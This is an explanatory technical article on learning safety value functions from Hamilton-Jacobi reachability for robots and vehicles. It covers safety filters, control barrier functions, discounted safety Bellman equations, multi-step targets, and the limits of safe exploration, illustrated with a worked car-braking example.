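# Learning safety value functions without unsafe exploration

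## What is a safety value function, and what is it used for?

A safety value function assigns a number to every possible state of a controlled system. The sign of the number indicates whether the system can still avoid failure forever, and the size indicates by what margin. Engineers use these functions to supervise cars, drones, legged robots and aircraft. The ordinary controller stays in control while the value is well above zero, and a protective controller takes over as the value approaches zero.

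The safety value function comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the set of situations from which a system can avoid a given danger. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists drones flying in wind, four-legged robots, F-16 fighter jets and race cars among the method's applications. The survey also explains why researchers want to learn the function. The classical method solves an equation on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the system, so engineers have used it in practice only on systems with at most six variables, and many robots have far more. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, but the learner may have to enter the dangerous situations that the function is meant to rule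 out.

### States, actions and failure

A state, s, describes the system at one moment in enough detail that the state and the actions taken from then on determine what happens next. A car's state might include its position, heading and speed. An action, a, is anything the controller can choose at that moment, such as a braking force or a steering angle. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The system's dynamics, f, map a state and an action to the next state, f(s, a).

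The designer then marks certain states as failures in themselves, such as a collision, a walking robot on its side, or a drone below ground level. These states form the failure set. The safety margin g(s) is a number for each state that is negative exactly in the failure set. It is usually a signed distance, meaning the distance to the boundary of the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside it (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*).

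The safety value function builds on that margin:

V(s) = sup over policies of [ inf over times t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ]

where s₀ = s and sₜ is the state at time t. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots with different bodies, gives the definition in this form. The formula reads most easily from the inside out. Fix a policy, let the system run from s for ever, and note the lowest margin along the way (inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that the run reaches or approaches). Then compare all policies and keep the best of those lowest margins (sup, the supremum). V(s) is thus the largest worst-moment margin that any policy can secure from s onward, and V(s) ≥ 0 means that the system can avoid failure for ever.

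Value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning add up rewards over time, so a good stretch can offset a bad one. A safety value function takes a minimum over time instead, so one collision makes V negative however well the rest of the journey goes.

The sign convention for safety values varies between papers. In every formula here, positive means safe, as it does for Wang and colleagues and in *CrossSafe*. Ganai and colleagues use positive values for violations, so anyone comparing results across the two conventions has to flip the sign of one.

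### Why "not failing now" differs from "safe"

The margin g describes only the present moment, but an action that breaks no rule now can make a later violation unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, regard this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In their example, a car is driving fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating causes no immediate collision but can make one unavoidable. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the extreme case of a car one metre from the curb at 80 km/h, and sort all states into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe. An irrecoverable, or doomed, state lies outside the failure set, but no policy can avoid failure from it.

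A car braking towards a wall makes the difference exact. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed in metres per second, and let the controller choose any braking rate up to b metres per second squared. The margin is simply g = d. (To measure how badly a run fails, let d go negative past the face of the wall, as though the car could drive on through it.) Under full braking the car takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. No policy stops it in less. The worst moment of the best run is the one at which the car comes to rest, and therefore

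V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

With b = 5, a car doing 20 m/s needs 400/10 = 40 metres.

| Distance d | Speed v | Margin g | Value V | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m/s | +50 | +10 | safe |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | +40 | 0 | safe only with full braking at once |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | +30 | −10 | doomed |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | +30 | +20 | safe |

The two cars at 30 metres have the same margin, but only the slower one can still stop in time. Even if the faster one brakes with full force immediately, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. Until then, an observer who checked only g would find no fault.

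Looking a fixed time ahead does not solve this problem. After one second of hard braking, the doomed car is still 12.5 metres from the wall, so a one-second forecast would pass it as safe. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, point out that nobody knows in advance how long the controller's prediction needs to be. The infinite horizon in the definition of V removes the need to choose a length. Wang and colleagues observe that, for many systems, V stops changing once the horizon is long enough for the controller to react. Four seconds is long enough for the car braking from 20 m/s.

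The example so far assumes that nothing but the brakes affects how the car slows. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) accounts for disturbances such as wind, road surface or other drivers by treating them as an opponent that acts within stated bounds. V is then the best margin the controller can secure against the worst disturbance within those bounds, and the guarantee holds only if the real disturbance stays within them. If a wet patch could reduce braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 50 metres and the value of the first car in the table drops from +10 to 0.

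### The safe set

The states with V(s) ≥ 0 make up the safe set, also called the viability kernel. On a chart of distance against speed, the car's safe set is everything on or above the curve d = v²/10. A safe set is control invariant, meaning that from each state in the set, some action keeps the system in the set, so a policy can keep it there for ever.

Many smaller sets have the same property. The set of parked cars is one, since a car that never moves never hits the wall, but a supervisor that used this set would never let the car drive. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) concludes that no other test of safety is less restrictive than the safe set, because the safe set contains every control-invariant set that avoids failure.

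In realistic systems, the boundary of the safe region is hard to guess from the failure set alone. Wang and colleagues computed it for a small vehicle with five state variables (two for position, then heading, speed and turning rate) on a track within a space of 6 by 4 metres. The safe region pulls away from the track's fixed edges as speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

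### The safety filter

V is mainly used in safety filters. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motorsport, describes a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that tests each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what replaces a rejected action. A separate task policy pursues the actual goal and does not need to account for safety.

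At each step, the task policy proposes an action a, and the filter computes the next state f(s, a). If V(f(s, a)) ≥ 0, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. A system that starts in the safe set stays there, because every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the system in it, and the filter either allows such an action or substitutes one.

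Suppose the car's filter makes one decision a second. When the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the task policy proposes holding that speed. That would put the car at 30 metres with V = −10, so the filter brakes fully instead. One second later the car is 32.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, and V is still +10, because under full braking the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. A filter that decided every half second would let the car hold its speed for another half second, until it was 40 metres from the wall, and then brake fully.

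This rule needs f, a model of the system. Without one, the filter can use the safety value of an action, which is the margin at the worst moment if the system takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A safety critic is a neural network that estimates this value or a related quantity, such as the probability of future failure. Sue and colleagues keep the task action when its estimated value exceeds a threshold and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. The threshold would be zero for a perfect critic, but they raise it because theirs is imperfect, which makes the filter intervene earlier. They used such a filter to keep a soft robotic limb within a set region.

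Because the filter does not depend on the task policy's goal, the task policy can be a person. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, built a filter for human drivers at the limits of a car's grip, with computing times of around 3 milliseconds, and tested it on a real vehicle. Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending the idea to chatbots. In their example, a child asks for help preparing food, the chatbot suggests fetching a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. A filter that anticipated this would have changed the suggestion to a microwave-safe bowl. This is still a research programme, and they acknowledge that it lacks a way to represent the state of a conversation and a way to specify hazards too numerous to list by hand.

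A practical fault of the switching rule is that it does nothing until the last moment and then takes full control. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the jittery behaviour that results when a task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary and the filter keeps pushing it back.

### Control barrier functions

A safety certificate is a function that proves a system stays safe, provided the function meets certain conditions everywhere they are required. V is one widely used kind. The other is the control barrier function, which smooths out the last-moment switch by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe region.

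Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system stays inside the region where a smooth function h is at least zero exactly when h never decreases on the region's boundary, provided that the slope of h does not vanish there. The modern definition extends that condition inwards. A smooth function h is a control barrier function if, at each state in its region, some available action satisfies

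rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. The region must also lie wholly outside the failure set. To filter with h, the controller picks, from the actions that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to what the task policy proposed. For systems in which the action enters the equations linearly, a computer can solve this small optimisation problem in real time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports control barrier functions at work on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

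The car's V can serve as h, with α(h) = h and time in seconds. When the car brakes at rate a, V falls at v(1 − a/b) metres per second, so the inequality requires a braking rate of at least b(1 − V/v). A car doing 20 m/s then has to start braking at 60 metres, gently at first. If it is still doing 20 m/s at 50 metres, it has to brake at at least 2.5 m/s², half its capacity. The switching filter would not intervene until 40 metres.

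V and a control barrier function differ mainly in how much freedom the designer has. The dynamics and the margin completely determine V, whereas any function that satisfies the inequality is a control barrier function. Wang and colleagues stress that there is no universal method for constructing one. Choi and colleagues show that the region of a valid control barrier function always lies inside the safe set that V defines, and a hand-made one usually covers only part of that set. V is itself a control barrier function if it is smooth throughout the safe set, but in general it is not. The raw margin usually does not satisfy the inequality. In the car example, at a distance of one metre and a speed of 20 m/s, the distance shrinks at 20 m/s however hard the car brakes.

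Suppose a cautious engineer assumes the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s² and chooses h = d − v²/8. This is a valid control barrier function for the car, whose brakes can actually deliver 5 m/s². At 45 metres and 20 m/s, h is −5 while V is +5, so h rules out some states from which the car could have stopped. The engineer gives up some freedom in exchange for a simple formula, which is often worthwhile. A designer who wrongly assumed 8 m/s² would get an equally simple formula, but it would give +5 at 30 metres and 20 m/s, marking the car as safe when it cannot stop in time.

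### Safety at every moment and safety on average

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement than V ≥ 0. Its standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers this formulation and six others, the strictest of which requires the safety constraint to hold at every step with probability one. The expected-cost formulation is popular partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

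A limit on average cost can still allow many crashes. Suppose each crash costs 1, and a car whose policy brakes late crashes on one approach in a thousand. The policy's expected cost is 0.001, well under a limit of 0.01, yet a fleet making 100,000 approaches a day would crash about 100 times daily. The limit also lets a low cost at one step make up for an excess at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) contrasts this with constraints on each step, which don't allow such offsetting.

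Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit explicitly permits some failure, which makes no sense when failure is catastrophic. They cite 25 as a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated test tasks. Wachi and colleagues include an inequality in their survey that shows how loose this limit is. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 only guarantees that this probability is at most 25, which is already true of any probability. A limit of zero does recover the strict requirement, because costs cannot be negative and so can average zero only if there are none.

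Wagner and colleagues grant that expected cost suits soft constraints such as wear or battery use, where a small excess does little harm. Requiring V ≥ 0 can also be too strict when disturbances are random. If gusts have no upper limit, no policy can guarantee that a drone will never crash, so V is negative everywhere and the designer has to accept a small probability of failure. Requiring V ≥ 0 is appropriate when disturbances have credible bounds and a single failure is unacceptable.

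### The trouble with learning it

Anyone who knows b can write down the car's V, but for a system without trustworthy equations, V has to be learned from experience. A filter depends on the sign of V, so an estimate 10 metres too high does no harm 500 metres from the wall. At 35 metres and 20 m/s, where the true value is −5, the same error makes a state where a crash is unavoidable look safe. Dallas and colleagues found that the most informative trajectories are those that only just avoid a violation, and that uniform sampling rarely produces them. They could calculate such trajectories from a model of their vehicle, but a learner without a model has to drive them.

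A driver who always brakes gently from 200 metres away learns that 200 metres is enough to stop, but learns very little about whether 42 metres is. The driver would have to try it to find out, and if the brakes actually deliver 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 metres and hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s. An engineer could avoid this risk by measuring the brakes on an empty runway, since the wall has no effect on them. A similar test wouldn't work for an aircraft close to a stall or a robot close to falling, because its behaviour changes near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

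Massiani and colleagues show that the learner can at least leave much of the safety value function unlearned. A filter that serves one particular task policy only has to rule out the "critical set". This set contains the failure-causing actions that are closer to the task policy's choice than the nearest safe action is, which the filter would otherwise pick by mistake. They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with a single state variable. After 20 short runs and 196 samples, the learner had a constraint that kept the system safe starting from nearly every state in the safe set, though it identified only 57% of the safe state-action pairs. The system entered the failure set four times during learning.

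However, counting failures understates the danger. Exposure is the number of times a learner takes an action after which no policy can guarantee safety, whether or not damage follows. A car that passes the 40-metre mark at 20 m/s without braking incurs an exposure at that point, even if a lucky patch of dry road then lets it stop in time. The actions that best reveal where V changes sign are also the most likely to be exposures.

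## How is a safety value function learned from samples?

Computing V directly from its definition would require comparing every policy over infinitely long runs, which no learner can do. A learner instead corrects its estimates until they satisfy an equation that links the value of a state to the values one step later. However, some wrong functions also satisfy the exact equation. The usual remedy, discounting, removes these wrong solutions but moves the boundary between safe and doomed states.

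### The safety Bellman equation

Split a run from state s into the present moment and everything after it. The worst moment of the run is either now, with margin g(s), or later. The controller cannot change g(s), but its action a determines the next state s′ = f(s, a), and V(s′) is the best worst-moment margin available from there. Therefore

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

This is the safety Bellman equation, the counterpart of Bellman's equation for total reward. The braking car satisfies it. From 40 metres and 20 m/s, one second of full braking brings the car to 22.5 metres and 15 m/s. The stopping distance at that speed is also 22.5 metres, so V(s′) = 0 and V(s) = min{40, 0} = 0.

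When f is known, a computer can solve the equation by value iteration. It starts with V = g, replaces every value with the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats. After k rounds, the estimate for a state is the smallest margin over the next k steps under the best choice of actions. For the doomed car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, with one-second steps, the estimates are 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10, and then stop changing. The estimate turns negative only in the third round because the car hits the wall just after the second step.

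### Why the equation has false solutions

Any constant value function below every margin satisfies the equation. If the car's value is −1,000 in every state, the right-hand side is min{g(s), −1,000} = −1,000 everywhere, so the equation holds even though this value function marks failure as unavoidable from every state. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, use this example to show that value iteration needs a particular starting point to reach the right answer.

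False solutions can also be local. A parked car 10 metres from the wall stays in the same state, so the equation becomes V = min{10, V}, which every number up to 10 satisfies. If a neural network's estimate for the parked car falls to −3 during training, no later update will correct it, and the error will spread to the estimates for moving cars that could have stopped there.

The true V is the largest solution of the equation, so false solutions can only err on the low side. If a function W satisfies the equation, then W(s) is at most g(s), and some action leads to a state where W is at least W(s). A controller that always chooses such actions keeps the margin at W(s) or above forever, so W(s) cannot exceed V(s). A learner that starts too high therefore has a better chance of finding V than one that starts too low. In experiments on a humanoid robot, *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues,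 2026) initializes its networks to rate every state strongly safe, because false alarms would otherwise reinforce themselves.

### Discounting

Value iteration converges from any starting point if each round is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9, two candidates that differ by at most 10 will differ by at most 9 after one round. Only one function can then satisfy the equation, because a round leaves solutions unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer together. The safety Bellman equation lacks this property, since the constant functions −1,000 and −2,000 stay 1,000 apart after any number of rounds.

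Ordinary reinforcement learning obtains a contraction by multiplying future rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. Akametalu and colleagues point out that the same trick misbehaves with a minimum. Discounting should make distant events matter less, but shrinking a distant positive margin makes the minimum more likely to select it. They therefore clip the margins to lie between −L and L, subtract L so that none is positive, discount, and add L back. In discrete steps their equation becomes

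V(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − γ)L + γ max over a of V(s′) },

which pulls the future towards the best possible margin. Because any starting point now works, an engineer can use the solution for one vehicle as the first guess for a similar one.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, pull the future towards the present margin instead. With positive meaning safe, the equation that Chen and colleagues reproduce from that work becomes

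V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues after the present step. With probability 1 − γ it ends there, and only the present margin counts. The update is a contraction because it shrinks the gap between any two candidate functions. If they differ by at most ε in every state, their maxima over actions also differ by at most ε. Taking the minimum with the same g(s) cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γε. For the parked car, the only solution is now V = 10, which is correct.

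According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, the largest system in the published results of Akametalu and colleagues has 3 state variables, while the largest in those of Fisac and colleagues, whose method needed no model of the system, has 18. Eighteen is three times the practical limit of grid methods.

### Learning from one transition

A learner without a model cannot compute the maximum over actions of V(s′), because it does not know where each action leads. It can instead estimate the safety value of each action, written Q(s, a). Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, measures the margin g(s) and observes the next state s′. It forms a target,

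y = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) },

and moves its estimate part of the way there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ y − Q(s, a) ],

where η is the learning rate. This is a temporal-difference update, so called because it uses the difference between estimates at successive times. The whole procedure is Q-learning with a different target.

Suppose the learner starts with every Q equal to the margin, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. It brakes fully for one second from 30 metres and 20 m/s and arrives at 12.5 metres and 15 m/s. The target is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 14.25, and the estimate falls from 30 to 22.1. The true value is −10, so the learner needs many more updates.

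The action does not have to be good, because the maximum in the target already represents the safest behaviour from s′ onward. A learner can therefore use transitions from any policy, including an unsafe one. The filter for a soft robotic limb described earlier also learned its action values by Q-learning without a model. Its designers tested it in simulation on two systems common in this literature: the double integrator (a mass pushed along a line by a bounded force) and the Dubins car (which moves at constant speed and can only steer).

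However, if all estimates start positive and every recorded margin is positive, these updates can only produce positive values. No state in the table will be marked as doomed until the data include a state in the failure set. A neural network may output a negative value by extrapolation, but nothing in the data supports that value.

### What discounting does to the boundary

The discounted equation has one solution, but it isn't V. Suppose a system has margin 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure with margin −1, k steps away. The true value is −1 throughout. With Fisac and colleagues' equation, the value at the failure is −1, and each step back gives

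V(k) = (1 − γ) + γ V(k − 1).

The gap between V and 1 therefore shrinks by a factor γ with each step. It starts at 2, so

V(k) = 1 − 2γᵏ.

This is positive as soon as γᵏ is below one half. Akametalu and colleagues' equation gives the same result here if L = 1.

| Steps to certain failure | True V | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.99 | V at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
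| 6 | −1 | −0.06 | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| 7 | −1 | +0.04 | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| 69 | −1 | +1.00 | +0.0003 | −0.87 |

At γ = 0.9, a state seven steps from certain failure looks safe. At γ = 0.99, so does a state 69 steps away, or 1.4 seconds for a robot making 50 decisions a second. A filter that uses the function with γ = 0.9 would first intervene six steps before the failure, when no action can prevent it.

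The error also depends on how the designer scales the margin. If the margin is 10 before the failure and −1 at it, the value k steps before the failure is V(k) = 10 − 11γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is already positive 10 steps before the failure, so the state looks safe. Clipping large positive margins reduces the error, since the distance to a faraway obstacle doesn't affect whether the system can avoid failure.

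The car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop, but the discounted boundary lies at 33 metres if γ = 0.9 and the controller acts once a second. A car that begins braking there hits the wall at over 8 m/s. Raising γ to 0.99 moves the boundary to 39.3 metres. If γ stays at 0.9 but the controller acts ten times a second, the boundary moves to about 14 metres because the discount applies ten times as often. An engineer who speeds up the controller therefore needs to raise γ too.

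These errors are dangerous because they always overestimate safety. Both discounted equations mix the worst future margin with a value at least as high, so their exact solutions are never below V. They may mark doomed states as safe, but they never mark safe states as doomed. The false solutions of the undiscounted equation err in the other direction and can mark safe states as doomed.

The usual compromise is to raise γ during training. Cutting an initial error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. Training at a low γ quickly gives a rough function with a short horizon, which is then the starting point for training at a higher γ. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches V. Rao and colleagues, who use an operator that learns reward and safety together, obtain the safe set in the same limit. But γ must stay below 1 to keep the contraction, so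 some states close to the boundary are still classified as safe even though failure from them is unavoidable.

### Keeping the sign exact

A filter that switches at V = 0 needs only the sign of V. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, exploit this by using the plain discount that Akametalu and colleagues rejected. Applied to avoiding failure, in discrete steps, their equation is

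V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged, so a run has a negative discounted margin exactly when it enters the failure set. The equation is still a contraction with factor γ. In the example above, it gives V(k) = −γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the value seven steps before the failure is −0.48, whereas Fisac and colleagues' equation gives +0.04.

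The drawback is that discounting shrinks the values. At 69 steps the same formula gives −0.0007, which a neural network can hardly distinguish from zero. On the safe side, every positive margin shrinks towards zero as time passes, so over an infinite horizon V is exactly 0 throughout the safe set. V then no longer measures how close a safe state is to the boundary, and a small error in the network can flip the sign anywhere. A finite horizon avoids this because the discounted margins stay above zero, but the designer again has to choose its length.

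El-Hajj and colleagues tested the equation on a double integrator, with two state variables, and on a Dubins car avoiding a round obstacle, with three. For each system, they trained on 200,000 batches of 16,384 sampled states, or 3.3 billion states in total. The learned boundary for the Dubins car closely matched the one from a conventional solver. However, this is an easy test of the discount. At the speed, turning rate and obstacle size they chose, a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second, and over one second the discount only reduces a value to 37% of its size.

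They also computed every target from known equations of motion, so the experiment is, as they acknowledge, approximate dynamic programming rather than learning from an unknown system. The convergence proof applies to the equation but not to the network, because each round of training fits a network to the new targets, and this fitting can undo the contraction.

Other recent papers obtain a contraction in different ways. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the minimum with a running cost, constructed so that the value is negative exactly in the states from which the system can reach a target set. *Contract2Reach* (2026) argues that discounted methods, including the running-cost method, learn a different function from the original V. Its own method gets the contraction from the way it divides the undiscounted equation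 into time steps. It solves a fixed-point problem at each step, working backwards in time, and converges to the original V, including its magnitudes.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Even with a good γ, a one-step update carries information about a failure back by only one step. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and will fall in two seconds, the fall is 100 steps away, and the target at each step in between depends on the network's estimate for the next step, including any errors. The learner could instead wait for the run to end and use the lowest margin recorded from s onward as the target. That target contains no estimates, but it requires complete runs and varies greatly between runs.

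Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. For each recorded state they draw a random number of steps n, with mean 1/(1 − λ), and use the target

y = min{ g(sₜ), …, g(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b }.

Here b is the network's estimate for the state n steps later with probability δⁿ, and otherwise a number too high to affect the minimum. The contraction factor is the average of δⁿ. With the paper's main settings, λ = δ = 0.99, the factor is about one half if n has no upper limit, so each round removes about half the error, compared with 1% for the one-step method at γ = 0.99. With δ fixed, the solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1, so greater accuracy no longer weakens the contraction.

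The method evaluates one fixed policy. A recorded run shows what that policy did, not what the safest policy could have done, so the learned value is the safety margin that this policy achieves. This margin is never higher than V, and where it is negative, a better policy may still be able to keep the system safe.

The experiments used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints in the simulated version and 29 in the real one. The network received 123 numbers describing the robot on flat ground, 310 on rough ground, where a height map was added, and 129 when the robot had to avoid thrown balls. For each task, 2,048 simulated robots ran for 1,000 steps, giving about two million states. To obtain enough failures, the experimenters disturbed the robots at the start of each episode. They then applied functions learned in simulation to recordings of the real robot made while they pushed it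 or threw balls at it.

The most important measure for a safety filter is how often the function calls a state safe when the run contains a failure at that moment or later:

| Test | One-step, discounted | Multi-step (λ = 0.99) | Trained on complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
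| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

Multi-step targets clearly help. With λ = 0.5, which looks two steps ahead on average, the rate on simulated flat ground rises to 32%, and with λ = 0 it is 47%, close to the one-step method's rate. Part of the gap probably reflects short training. The next state's value comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. In the 2,000 gradient steps of the simulated tests, this copy moved 5% of the way to the current network 200 times, so a one-step method had little chance to carry information back from a distant fall. But the one-step method also did badly in the real-robot tests, which allowed 10,000 steps.

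On the real robot, the multi-step function missed a fifth to nearly a third of the states that led to failure, far too many for a filter that has to work alone. Training on complete runs did little better on flat ground, so most of the error seems to come from the move from simulation to hardware rather than from the learning rule. There λ = 0.5 did slightly better than 0.99, missing 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that long horizons depend on predictable motion, which noisy sensors obscure, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls accurately. Their labels are also estimates, because they assume a robot that is safe when a recording ends stays safe.

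### Learning the slope as well as the value

A control barrier filter based on V needs the rate at which V would change under each available action. With a model, one can compute this rate from the slope of V and the equations of motion. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns it from transitions instead.

One of their networks estimates V, and another estimates the rate of change of V under each action. The filter then applies the control barrier condition in the form

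rate of change of V ≥ −αV,

where the user sets α. A larger α lets the system approach the boundary faster. Finding the closest action that meets the condition is a quadratic program, the QP of the title. Each network has its own update with a discount, and each update is a contraction as long as the other network stays fixed. In practice both change together, so the proof does not cover the full procedure.

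Kim and Kim raise the discount factor from about 0.905 per step to 0.9999, much further than Chen and colleagues do for their one-step baseline. In the worked example above, certain failure then starts to look safe 6,932 steps away instead of 7. On a double integrator that had to keep its position between −1.4 and 1.4, the learned value and slope matched the exact solution at four time steps between 0.1 and 0.005, including where the exact slope jumps.

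After training, they ran the filter a million times on each of four simulated systems. On the double integrator and two balancing pendulums, some action always met the condition. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, no action met it in 0.23% of calls, or about 2,300 times, and the filter then used the action that raised its estimate of V fastest. With an exact V, some action always meets the condition inside the safe set. So in each of those calls, either the networks were wrong or the robot was in a state that the filter should have kept it out of. Hopper is also a harder case than the theory allows for, because its motion changes abruptly when the foot hits the ground.

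A version that switched to the safest action only near the boundary did worse in the learning tasks, which supports using a smooth filter. But the networks do not start out safe. They learn while the system runs, and each training episode ends when the system violates the constraint.

### Reaching a safe place

Many tasks require a system to arrive somewhere as well as avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be a number that is at least zero exactly when s is in the target set. The reach-avoid value is the largest margin by which some policy can reach the target without failing on the way, and it satisfies

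V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }.

The inner maximum lets the system either count as having arrived now or continue, while the outer minimum still penalises any failure before arrival. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) adds a discount factor to this equation and proves that Q-learning converges under conditions similar to the usual ones. According to Ganai and colleagues, the largest system in that paper's results has six state variables.

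Here discounting is conservative. It treats the run as if it may end at any step, and a system that has not reached its target by then counts as having failed, so the discounted value never exceeds the true one. Hsu and colleagues can therefore approximate the reach-avoid set from the inside as closely as they like. They do not extend this guarantee to neural networks. Instead, they treat the network's output as untrusted, and a supervisor checks it by predicting ahead with a model.

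An engineer who already knows a set of states where the system can stay safe, called a base set, can use it to correct the direction of the discounting error. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "safe-arrival" value that is γᵏ if the system reaches the base set after k steps without failing first, and 0 otherwise. (The paper writes β for γ.) In a deterministic system, a positive value means that a safe route to the base set exists, however long it is. At γ = 0.99, arrival after 69 steps gives a value of 0.5, while a doomed state has a value of 0 no matter how far off the failure is. For the car, the base set could be all states in which it is parked short of the wall. The method misses states from which the system could avoid failure forever but can't reach the base set, such as that of an aircraft that can circle but not land.

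### When outcomes are random

The equations so far assume that an action has one outcome, or that the controller prepares for the worst outcome in a bounded set. If outcomes are random, a temporal-difference update averages them. Suppose a gust is equally likely to leave a drone at a value of +10 or −10. The average is 0, which marks the state as barely safe even though the drone crashes half the time.

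The safety value can instead be a probability. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines it as the probability of never failing. This value is zero inside the failure set. In any other state, it equals the expected value at the next step under the best action. A value of zero everywhere is again a false solution to this equation, and the equation is not a contraction in general.

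A discount fixes this problem by making the value the probability of staying safe until an episode of random length ends, where the episode stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The choice of γ therefore determines the average length of operation that the value covers. If every step carries a 0.1% risk of failure, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. At γ = 0.99, where an episode lasts 100 steps on average, the learned value would be about 0.91, and at γ = 0.999 it would be about 0.50. A designer who sets a threshold for such a value has to state the length of operation it refers to.

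## Must a learner fail to learn what is dangerous, and how often?

A Q-learning table that starts with positive estimates marks no state as doomed until its data include a failure. Changing the learning rule does not solve this problem, because a learner with no prior knowledge must either try an action to find out whether it is dangerous or avoid it forever. The number of failures depends largely on how easy dangerous actions are to detect, and in some settings it has a finite limit.

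### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a robot comes to a bridge it has never crossed. In one world the bridge holds and in another it collapses, but the two worlds are otherwise identical. Until the robot steps onto the bridge, it observes the same things in both worlds, so any rule it follows produces the same decisions in both. A rule that takes the robot across will therefore make it fall in the second world, while one that keeps it off will prevent it from learning that the bridge is sound in the first.

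Choosing at random doesn't help. Let p be the probability that the robot ever steps onto the bridge. This can depend only on what the robot observes before stepping, which is the same in both worlds, so p is the same too. In the dangerous world the robot falls with probability p, and in the harmless one it has probability 1 − p of never using the bridge. These probabilities add up to one, so no learner can make both small.

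*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a paper on when an agent should abstain from acting, treats this as the fundamental obstacle to safe exploration. A learner can abstain from crossing the bridge only if it knows that standing still is safe. If it knows of no safe action, its first move is a risk. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) concludes that a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot achieve zero violations.

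### Knowledge that can replace a failure

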